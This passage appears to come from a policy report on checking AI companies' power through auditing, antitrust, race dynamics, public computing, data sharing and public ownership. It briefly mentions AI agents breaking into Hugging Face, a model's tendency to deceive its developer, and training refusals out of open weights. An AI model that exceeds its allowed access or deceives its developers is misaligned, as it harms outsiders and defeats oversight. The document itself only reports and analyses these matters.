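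Public auditors could reduce capture. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a controlled experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

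A model's tendency to deceive its developer is harder to measure than a factory's smoke, so even an honest auditor of AI models could miss a serious problem. Illinois lets the company choose its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat's audits of factory pollution. New York makes developers fund their regulator through a compulsory charge, and a state could use such a charge to pay auditors that it assigns itself. The European Commission comes closest to this, because it can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

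## Competition policy and the risk of a faster race

Auditors and regulators check how a company uses its power, while competition policy is meant to reduce that power by keeping enough rivals in a market that customers and suppliers can go elsewhere. In AI this has an unusual drawback, because companies racing each other may take less care over safety.

### What competition law forbids

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, has three main prohibitions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. Section 2 forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding its rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

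None of these makes it illegal to be large, or even to be a monopolist. A company that wins its whole market with a better product has broken no law, and it may charge whatever its customers will pay. Google relies on this principle in its appeal against a ruling that it monopolised internet search. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). European law also permits dominance, but unfairly high prices can count as an abuse of a dominant position.

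Competition law therefore misses much of AI companies' power. Google got its quarter of the world's AI compute largely by designing chips and building data centres, which excludes nobody. American courts protect lobbying from antitrust claims even when competitors lobby together for a law that would hurt everyone else. Elon Musk's decision about Starlink coverage near Crimea would have raised the same problem if SpaceX had won every customer fairly. Marciniak thinks private control is most dangerous where a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Competition policy mainly addresses the difficulty of replacing the provider, and he concludes it is necessary but not sufficient.

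### Two views of its purpose

American courts mostly apply the consumer-welfare standard, which the legal scholar Robert Bork defended in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Under this standard, a merger or business practice is harmful if it leaves consumers with higher prices, less output or worse products. Bork was reacting to decisions such as *Von's Grocery* (1966), in which the Supreme Court blocked a merger between two supermarket chains that together had only 7.5% of grocery sales in Los Angeles. Economic evidence can help judges apply his standard.

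Louis Brandeis, who advised President Woodrow Wilson and later joined the Supreme Court, wanted the law to disperse economic power, even at some loss of efficiency, because he thought that large private fortunes and companies endangered democracy. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, revived this view in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). She argued that Amazon had kept prices low for years while it gained control of the infrastructure its rivals depended on, and that an authority focused on short-term prices would notice the danger too late.

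Khan's argument fits AI quite well. Many chatbots are free and the price of a given level of capability has been falling, so it would be hard to show that consumers are already being harmed. A follower of Brandeis would still see a reason to act, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

A judge can't work out from Brandeis's goal whether five owners are too few or ten would be enough, and so might follow his own politics. Breaking up an efficient company can raise prices for people who can't afford to pay more. The consumer-welfare standard is also broader than its critics sometimes suggest, because it covers quality and innovation as well as price. Brandeis's view is more convincing as a reason for legislatures to write rules for particular industries than as a reason for courts to reinterpret old statutes.

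### Break-ups and milder orders

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government wanted him to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, partly because Google hadn't used Chrome to illegally restrain competition. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results.

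Mehta's reasons had a lot to do with AI. He thought chatbots had become a more serious threat to Google than any traditional search engine, and he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app so that Google couldn't repeat its strategy there. But he let Google go on paying for default placement, since a ban would have hurt browser and phone companies that depend on the money. Dreid (2026) reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that state governments complain Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

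Even these milder orders have been slow to take effect. In May 2026 Mehta denied Google's request to suspend part of them during its appeal, but Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that by 30 October he was worried about continued delays in preparing for them. A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found in April 2025 that Google had also monopolised parts of online advertising technology, but on 2 September 2026 she too rejected a break-up. She instead ordered measures including connections to an open bidding standard, the export of publishers' data and six years of monitoring, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

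The FTC fared worse against Meta. It tried to undo the purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which it had blocked at the time. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly and had failed to do so. He found that TikTok competes with Meta, partly because many Indian users turned to Instagram and Facebook when India banned TikTok in 2020. The case took almost five years to decide, and the market changed in that time. A similar case about frontier models could easily be out of date before trial because the leading developer changes so often.

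The D.C. Circuit will hear arguments in both the Google search and Meta cases in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

### Separating cloud from model development

A legislature could forbid companies from owning both a cloud service and a frontier AI developer. The Hepburn Act of 1906 placed a similar restriction on American railways by barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Otherwise, a railway that owned coal mines could have kept competing mines short of wagons. Google is in a comparable position when it rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI laboratory. A ban on owning both would require Google to sell either its cloud business or the laboratory that makes Gemini.

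The rule would remove cloud companies' motive to favour their own models, so regulators wouldn't need to investigate every refusal to supply. It would also have drawbacks. Google designs its chips and models together, and a separated supplier would add its own profit margin to the price of compute. Money from cloud services and advertising also lets Google develop models without depending on investors. Separation seems hard to justify while cloud companies are still eager to rent to rival developers, but the case for it would be much stronger if they began to refuse.

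### Interoperability and access

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids much of the delay by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper has monopolised a market. It has fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the Act, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*.

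On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two decisions that apply the Act to AI. The first, on interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together), requires Google to let competing assistants use features of its Android phone software that Gemini can use, such as voice activation and taking actions inside other apps. BTW Media reports that most of these changes are due by August 2027. The second requires Google to share anonymised data about searches and clicks with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web. The sharing starts in January 2027, with a formula for fair prices, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

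Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the Android decision because access to five of the features will depend on a certification scheme run by Google. Some such control is reasonable, since an assistant that can act inside a banking app could do a lot of damage, but it also allows Google to delay its competitors in the name of security. Part of the DMA's earlier record is also discouraging. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) mentions 56 formal interoperability requests to a single mobile platform, none of which had produced a working technical solution. The July decisions are more detailed, which may help, although the European Commission (2026) notes that such proceedings can't themselves lead to fines.

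The Commission also wants to extend the DMA to cloud computing. In June it reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated gatekeepers, even though neither meets the Act's usual numerical thresholds. One of these is 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suits a social network better than a service sold to companies. Together the two have 55% of the European cloud market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. The final decision was still pending in early December. If the Commission designates them, they will have six months to make it easier for customers to leave and to stop favouring their own products. A European hospital could then move its records from Azure more easily, though perhaps only to Amazon or Google.

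### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Authorities find it easier to stop a merger than to undo one. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, for about $12.93 billion. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, published by NDTV). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

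The merger would not change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in either market, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face hosts models. It could still harm competition if Nvidia made Hugging Face work better with Nvidia's chips than with AMD's or Google's, which would discourage developers from switching. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to all chip makers. The department could make such a promise easier to enforce by putting it into a court order, but someone would still have to notice subtle favouritism in the software. Blocking the deal would avoid that problem, but the site would lose any benefit from Nvidia's money.

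The department is also investigating Nvidia's conduct more broadly. Officials have asked whether Nvidia gave more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from Groq, a start-up. In 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers without buying the company.

Deals like the one with Groq often escape merger review because no shares change hands. When Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of the developer Inflection, the European Commission couldn't rule on the deal for jurisdictional reasons, while Britain's competition authority reviewed it as a merger and cleared it, according to Mayer Brown. Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies must report such deals in advance. A reporting duty would close this gap, though it shouldn't stop individual researchers from changing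 jobs.

### What happened after the Bell decree

The best evidence that access remedies can work is the US government's 1956 settlement with Bell. Bell ran most of the American telephone system, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The government sued it in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the equipment market. The settlement kept the company intact but required it to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, free of charge. It also largely confined Bell to telecommunications.

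In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effects by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since new patents cite the older ones they build on. They compared Bell's patents with those of other owners, matched by age, technical field and number of citations before the lawsuit. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra rise for Bell's patents was due to the decree. Citations by other companies rose by about 17% over the first five years, with much of the increase coming from young and small firms.

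The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor with a free licence had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing works only if the dominant company can't keep competitors out of the market.

This finding applies fairly directly to AI. A free licence to Google's patents would do little for a start-up that couldn't obtain chips or reach users. The comparison has limits, because patent citations measure the spread of ideas and are a poor guide to safety or political power. Patents also make inventions public, whereas much of what a frontier developer knows is secret. Forcing a developer to share its secrets or its models would go much further than the Bell decree, and could speed up every rival at once.

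### A model of a careless race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the danger of such a speed-up in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Dafoe cites their paper in his own warning about races. Their model has four steps:

1. Each team has some capability, a number that it can't change.
2. It chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1.
3. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the decisive AI.
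4. That AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader chooses caution s, the team in second place can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − lead, where the lead is the difference in their capabilities. Overtaking is then worth about s − lead to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. It prefers to overtake if:

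s − lead > (1 − e) × s, which means s > lead / e

The leader will therefore choose s = lead / e, the most caution it can exercise without being overtaken, or s = 1 if lead / e is above 1.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and e is 0.5, the lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a caution of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.8 shrinks the lead to 0.1, which lowers caution to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. A third team with a capability of 0.3 would not change the lead or the risk. In this version of the model, a new competitor raises the risk only if it comes close to the front.

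More teams make a close race more likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, the average chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is a reason to focus disclosure laws on companies' precautions and to be somewhat cautious about publishing exactly how far ahead each company is.

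The percentages depend entirely on the model's assumptions. It assumes a single race for one prize, with no regulator or customers, in which any caution slows developers down. Real precautions sometimes make a product better, for example by preventing an AI assistant from deleting a company's files. Mark Zuckerberg similarly argues in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that consumers won't buy a dangerous product and that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models. That incentive is weaker when the damage falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

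Recent conduct only partly fits the model. Anthropic's policy of pausing only when it has a significant lead closely resembles the leader's choice in the model. But OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 while several rivals were close behind, which the model wouldn't predict.

### If one developer wins

In the model, a lone developer would choose full caution because it has no competitors. This result alone doesn't justify a monopoly, because the model covers only the risk of accidents. A single developer with decisive AI would also have the unchecked power that makes extreme concentration so dangerous, and its safety precautions wouldn't stop its owners from abusing that power.

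Adding more developers doesn't prevent this in the model, because one team always wins outright, however many compete. If real AI development works that way, extra rivals make the race more dangerous and power still ends up with one of them. If several developers can share the frontier indefinitely, as they have so far, competition disperses power. A company also loses much less by falling out of first place for a few months, so it has less reason to take risks with safety. The disagreement over competition is therefore largely about whether a lead in AI will keep growing.

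Since nobody knows which answer is right, the most attractive policies would help in either case. Keeping Hugging Face independent of Nvidia would preserve a route to users without creating a new frontier developer. Android access would let people choose among assistants that mostly exist already, although the extra revenue would help some of their developers catch up. The European decision on search data usefully limits recipients to developing and improving search services with it, but compliance will be hard to check inside a company that trains both a search engine and a general model.

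Separating cloud from model development has a less certain effect. The number of frontier developers would stay the same, but an independent cloud company would be willing to rent computing power to trailing laboratories, which could narrow the lead. Making a leading developer license its newest model to competitors would narrow it much more. The worst case in the theoretical model is splitting the leading laboratory into two equal halves, which would reduce both the lead and developers' caution to zero.

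Breaking up only American companies might also strengthen foreign ones. Biancotti and Ciocca, in *Data superpowers in the age of AI*, warned in 2018 that if Western countries weakened their own technology giants while China left its companies alone, the result might be a Chinese monopoly in AI. They focused mainly on data, which now looks less decisive than compute, and they raised the danger as a question for research. A dominant company can use the same argument against almost any regulation, so the argument should count most against remedies that would slow frontier research and very little against a rule on Android or cloud contracts.

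### Agreeing to slow down

Competitors could also avoid the race by agreeing to be cautious. In the three-team example, the leader's caution of 0.2 results in an outcome worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to each of the others. If all three made and kept a promise of full caution, the leader would get 1 and the others 0.5 each. But the team in second place could win by secretly lowering its caution to just under 0.9, so the teams would need a way to check that they were all keeping the promise.

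In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei suggested that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass certain tests before further development. They might also limit the compute they use for training. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him the same day.

Six days later, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. To win, they would have to prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. They would also have to show that they lost something. A judge recently dismissed a similar consumer case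 against Google because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed.

A real agreement would be much riskier. Courts treat some deals between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise to slow down could fall into the first group, and that even a compelling safety reason would then be unlikely to save it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

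Some lawyers are more hopeful, including David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. His argument is strongest for a disaster that would destroy the market. But courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also collude to be less careful. The European Commission fined car makers about $1 billion after they agreed not to clean their exhaust gases better than the law required.

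AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Ferguson, Khan and two other current or former enforcers are sceptical. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

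He is right about much of that work. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing reports of dangerous model behaviour or methods of defence is very similar. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of research is legally riskier. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but a favourable answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Informal encouragement from the government wouldn't protect the companies either. Oil companies that acted together to support petrol prices in the 1930s argued that officials had tacitly approved the scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

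Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing the checkpoints into law. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, and they may lobby for it together. A statute would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pact, and it would let elected representatives decide how much progress to give up for safety. But it wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories outside American jurisdiction, and if they kept going while American companies waited, the race would become closer.

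## Public computing, shared data and technological sovereignty

A state can also try to depend less on the large AI companies by building its own computers, organising its own data or finding other suppliers. France has tried all three since 2018, so there is now some evidence of how well Villani's programme worked.

### What technological sovereignty means

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain and use essential technology without depending on a foreign power or firm. It is a matter of degree. A ministry that could move its files to another cloud company within a month is much less dependent than one that would need three years.

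Sovereignty differs from self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home. Even the United States relies on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. A small state with two foreign suppliers in different countries may be safer than one with a single domestic supplier that is years behind. Protectionism, which favours domestic sellers, can reduce sovereignty. If a country without chip factories taxed imported chips, its researchers would have fewer of them.

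A country can gain technological sovereignty without gaining democratic control over the technology. A national champion such as Mistral, a French AI developer, could let ministries stop relying on American models, but voters wouldn't choose its directors or see its internal safety tests. French law can bind Mistral more easily than a company in California, though a government with only one champion may hesitate to restrain it. State ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. In September 2025 the French army opened Asgard, a classified supercomputer with no internet connection, which makes the army more independent but gives the public no say in how the army uses it.

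Verdegem proposes organising AI as a commons to share its benefits and give society a larger role in governing it. A country could do this while still buying its chips abroad.

A public option is a publicly provided service offered alongside private ones. Suppose a cloud company charges a university €3 an hour for a GPU. If the university can get the same hour on a public computer for €2, the company has to lower its price or risk losing the customer. This works only if the public computer has time to spare. Running the computer also means the state has engineers who know what computing costs and can tell when a supplier is exaggerating.

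### Jean Zay and the AI institutes

The fullest assessment of the French programme is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. The auditors found that about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely undone. The state had committed almost €1.3 billion of the €1.5 billion it planned for the first phase, from 2018 to 2022. Research received €588 million, more than planned, while support for AI in the wider economy received €114 million instead of €390 million. University courses below doctoral level received none of their planned €128 million.

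The supercomputer, Jean Zay, is the clearest success. It opened near Paris in 2019 with a speed of 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion operations per second). Ezratty had warned that it would be out of date on its first day, and it was far slower at launch than the American machine Summit, which ran at 200 petaflop/s. But upgrades raised its speed to 37 petaflop/s in 2022 and later to 126. Researchers who publish their work openly can use it free of charge, with help from engineers. This arrangement inspired the EU's later "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with support for their users.

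Jean Zay is too small to put much pressure on cloud companies' prices. The Cour des comptes puts demand for the enlarged machine at more than five times what it can supply, so most of that demand must be met elsewhere or go unmet. A larger French supercomputer, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026.

As Ezratty predicted, Jean Zay runs on American chips from Nvidia. Depending on a chip designer is milder in one respect than depending on a cloud company, which can close a customer's account overnight. If Nvidia refused to sell any more chips, those already installed would keep working, and the state would have years to find another supplier, although its machine would gradually fall behind.

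In 2022 an international group of researchers used the public supercomputer Jean Zay to train Bloom, an open language model. The auditors consider it about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Nobody turned Bloom into a product like ChatGPT, and the auditors blame this on the lack of strong leadership to bring together companies and enough money.

The four AI institutes that France selected in 2019 had 150 research chairs. Inria, the national computer science institute, estimates that in four years they involved more than 500 researchers and funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. But the institutes started work in earnest only in 2021, and only 8% of the chairs were international. Their successors still rely on temporary grants, which don't let universities hire permanent teachers. Companies also pay AI specialists far more, which is why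 Villani had wanted to double starting salaries.

France rose from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, too fast for institutes that train doctoral students to explain much of the rise. The country also has twice as many AI start-ups as in 2021, but nobody has shown how many would have existed without the programme. The auditors found the government's spending records so incomplete that even the programme's cost is approximate.

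### The Health Data Hub

The largest test of Villani's plan for shared data was in health. A law of July 2019 created the Health Data Hub to give researchers a single place to access medical records with patients' names removed. Its most valuable content was to be a copy of the national health insurer's database, which covers treatment across the population. The state chose Microsoft's Azure cloud to host the platform.

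American law can require cloud companies to hand over data they hold anywhere in the world. Because of this risk, France's data regulator, the CNIL, never approved a transfer of the whole insurance database, according to Boursorama's *Les données de santé françaises vont quitter les serveurs de Microsoft*. It did approve smaller projects, including one covering 10 million people that the member of parliament Maurel complained about in *Hébergement des données de santé par Microsoft*. In March 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, recognised the legal risk but found the hub's safeguards sufficient, as Next's *Scaleway remporte l'hébergement des données de santé à la place de Microsoft* reports.

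The government had said in October 2020 that it was preparing a move to a French or European host, as Latombe (2023), in *Appel d'offres pour nouvel hébergeur du HDH*, reminded the health minister. On paper the move looked easy. A 2019 study on the website of the Health Data Hub (2024) put the cost of exporting data at about €0.07 per gigabyte:

100,000 gigabytes × €0.07 = €7,000

However, the hub had also built its security around Azure's services for encrypting data, managing users' access and running software. Its director, Hela Ghariani, described the difficulty under oath to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). Eight cloud companies bid to replace Microsoft, and none met all of the more than 350 technical requirements. She judged that European services had improved enough since 2023 for the hub to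 work around what was missing. In April 2026 the hub chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French group Iliad.

The existing projects have not yet moved to the new host. More than 250 were running on Azure in April, and Ghariani said the hub would keep that platform for another 12 to 18 months. On that timetable, Microsoft would keep hosting data until at least spring 2027, although the hub, now called the Plateforme des données de santé, had promised a gradual exit during 2026 in its annual report (2026). Scaleway should be ready to host a copy of the main insurance database around the end of 2026 or early 2027. In October, Alliancy's *Une IA médicale sous contrôle européen* (2026) still called Scaleway the "future" host.

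Microsoft's role delayed the hub, but it can't explain all the disappointing results of data sharing. On 26 November 2026 the Cour des comptes published a separate audit of 54 data warehouses set up by hospitals. The state had given 16 of them €75 million, and fewer than half of those 16 could cite any scientific publications based on their data, according to Vidal's *Entrepôts de données de santé*. Most hospitals expected to need public money indefinitely, which the auditors take as a sign that companies see little commercial value in the data. Some research may not have been published yet, but the results so far support Ezratty's warning that a dataset isn't a product. The auditors also found that the hub had failed to unite hospitals and other data holders.

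### Public and private computing compared

The table compares public computing with a leading private cluster, counting every chip as one Nvidia H100. The last column gives the time for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the trillion-parameter example used earlier for the legal thresholds. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its advertised peak:

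training time = operations / (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| Computer | AI chips | Compared with Jean Zay | One large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay (its H100s only) | 1,456 | 1 | 6.5 years |
| Jupiter, Germany (an EU AI factory) | About 24,000 | 16 times | 145 days |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed in 2023 | At most 65,000 | 45 times | 53 days |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 69 times | 35 days |
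| xAI's Colossus, Memphis, in 2025 | About 200,000 | 137 times | 17 days |

The American figure is a generous upper limit. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers time on existing supercomputers and donated cloud services, so it has no single machine whose chips can be counted. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The whole sum would have bought 65,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including installation. The pilot programme that began in 2024 was much smaller.

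In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five gigafactories. Together they would have about 500,000 chips, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of that year. The gigafactories' chips would be newer than the H100, but private companies are buying newer chips too. The gap in electricity is also wide. Jean Zay was expected to use 24 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 2.7 megawatts, while OpenAI's contract with Oracle is for 4,500 megawatts.

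The table suggests that a gigafactory could train one very large model in about five weeks, but it still wouldn't match a frontier developer. The calculation assumes that every chip works on a single project, whereas a public computer has to serve many universities and companies. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run and need computing power afterwards to serve customers. Europe could build a respectable model this way if governments agreed to make other users wait, but keeping up with several American companies year after year would take far more.

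Public computers are much better suited to auditing. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. Testing a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on a billion tokens would therefore take:

2 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 10²⁰ operations

At the speed assumed in the table, Jean Zay could do this in about three minutes. In practice it might take ten times as long, since running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, but that is still only half an hour. Auditors are more likely to lack access to the model than to lack chips, and a gigafactory wouldn't help if developers refused to give them that access.

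Public computers can also be used to support research that companies have no reason to fund, and to adapt existing models for hospitals or courts. These uses are worthwhile and don't need a machine the size of Colossus.

### Procurement as a cheaper route

Governments buy a lot of computing, so they can change suppliers' behaviour through the conditions in their contracts. France does this with SecNumCloud, a security certificate from its cybersecurity agency. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the prime minister made the certificate compulsory for private clouds that host the state's most sensitive data. To get it, a company must show that the data it hosts is not subject to foreign laws such as the American Cloud Act.

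The rule seems to have encouraged French companies to offer more. OVHcloud obtained the certificate for its public cloud on 1 September and plans to offer the service in Italy, Germany and Poland, according to CNA's *OVHcloud gets French security certification for public cloud, plans European roll-out*. About fifteen providers now qualify. But the process is slow. Free Pro, another Iliad subsidiary, needed almost 35 months instead of the 18 to 24 it had expected, according to Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*. A start-up might run out of money before obtaining the certificate. Even Scaleway hadn't finished the process when it won the Health Data Hub contract.

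The certificate protects data from foreign courts better than it protects customers from foreign suppliers. Clubic notes that OVHcloud has a certified service based on software from VMware, which the American company Broadcom owns. Broadcom couldn't hand over a ministry's files, but it could raise its prices or stop providing updates. The rule also works as protectionism, since it largely excludes American cloud companies. French cloud companies therefore have an interest in extending it to data that isn't very sensitive.

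Protection need not be expensive. Ghariani told parliament that Scaleway's bid was among the cheapest and that she expected no substantial difference in running costs. The main extra expense is paying for two platforms during the move. A future contract could reduce this by requiring open standards for security and user access as well as for data. It could also require long notice before a service ends, which would matter to any institution that fears losing its email as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor did.

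Procurement rules don't cover everything. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that hospitals' data warehouses don't always have to use a certified host. Staff may also ignore official systems. Government inspectors estimate that up to 40% of French public employees may be using AI tools without authorisation, which Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) call "shadow AI". A ministry that wants to keep its documents away from foreign chatbots has to give its staff equally useful tools.

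### Open-weight models and misuse

A ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and the developer can't withdraw it. In October 2026 the health technology company Tandem Health launched a medical assistant that runs open models on Scaleway's machines, so that patients' data stay on European servers. A government can support such models by paying for their training, testing them or buying services that use them. France has committed €58 million to shared resources for generative AI, including open models, though it had paid out only €9 million by June 2025.

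This route is cheap because somebody else has usually paid for the training, but it also depends on that developer's later decisions. If the developer kept its next version closed, the government would be left with the old one, which might be far behind within a year or two.

The main objection to releasing model weights openly is that people could misuse them. The developer of a closed model can block a criminal's account, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals and use it in private. If the model helped someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, a government that had funded its release would share responsibility.

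Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Open models also help defenders, who can study and adapt them to find weaknesses in their own software. The marginal-risk argument is a good one for releasing a model whose abilities are already widespread, but it is much weaker for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because criminals have nothing comparable to use instead. A government could fund open models on condition that independent testers examine them before release, and keep the most dangerous ones on secure public computers where approved researchers can use them.

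### Small states and joint provision

A country of two million people can own part of a gigafactory that it couldn't build alone. The EU already buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through EuroHPC. Buying jointly spreads the fixed cost and gives small countries a stronger position when negotiating with Nvidia. Similarly, the European Commission ran a €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services and selected four providers, including Scaleway, to serve EU institutions (Compare the Cloud, *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*).

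Work on languages is also well suited to cooperation. ALT-EDIC, an alliance of 25 EU countries, works on AI in European languages and has €88 million, or about €3.5 million per country. Private developers have little commercial reason to collect good training text in Estonian or Maltese, so even modest public spending could make a difference for these languages.

Joint provision is harder when partners want different levels of protection. The EU's planned health data space will let researchers in one country use records from another. Its rules require hosting in the EU, with exceptions, and less protection than French law does. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, asked Ghariani what would happen if a country such as Hungary applied only the minimum. She expected France to refuse to share data with such countries and the courts to settle the resulting disputes. The detailed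 security rules may not be ready until mid-2027.

A small country also has to consider where the shared computer is. If Estonia replaced an American cloud with time on a machine in Germany, it would still depend on a foreign government, but one bound by EU law that Estonia helps to make. Few regions outside Europe have comparable shared courts and budgets. A small state in a region without them may do better to run open-weight models on computers rented from companies in two different countries, and to practise switching between them.

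## Public shares, nationalisation and emergency powers

A state that can't build a rival to the leading AI companies could take a share in them or take them over. Owners normally receive the profits, vote on directors and major decisions, and, through those directors, control who runs the company from day to day. A government can acquire some of these rights without the others.

| Policy | Claim on income | Vote or veto | Day-to-day command |
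|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Yes | No | No |
| Windfall clause | Yes, on very large profits | No | No |
| Non-voting public shares | Yes | No | No |
| Golden share | Little or none | Veto over specified decisions | No |
| Majority ownership | In proportion to the shares | Wins most votes | Indirectly, through directors |
| Order under the US Defense Production Act | No | No | Only over the goods or services ordered |
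| Full nationalisation | All of it | Yes | Yes |

Policies that share a company's profits with the public don't necessarily control the risks it creates, and vice versa. A company that pays half its profits to the public can still release a dangerous model, while a government with a golden share could block the release but might earn nothing from the models it allows.

### Taxes and the global minimum

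A profit tax is one of the few policies in the table that host states can easily use. France can tax what an American developer earns in France, but it can't nationalise a laboratory in California. Dafoe asked whether governments could agree on a global tax system instead of undercutting one another.

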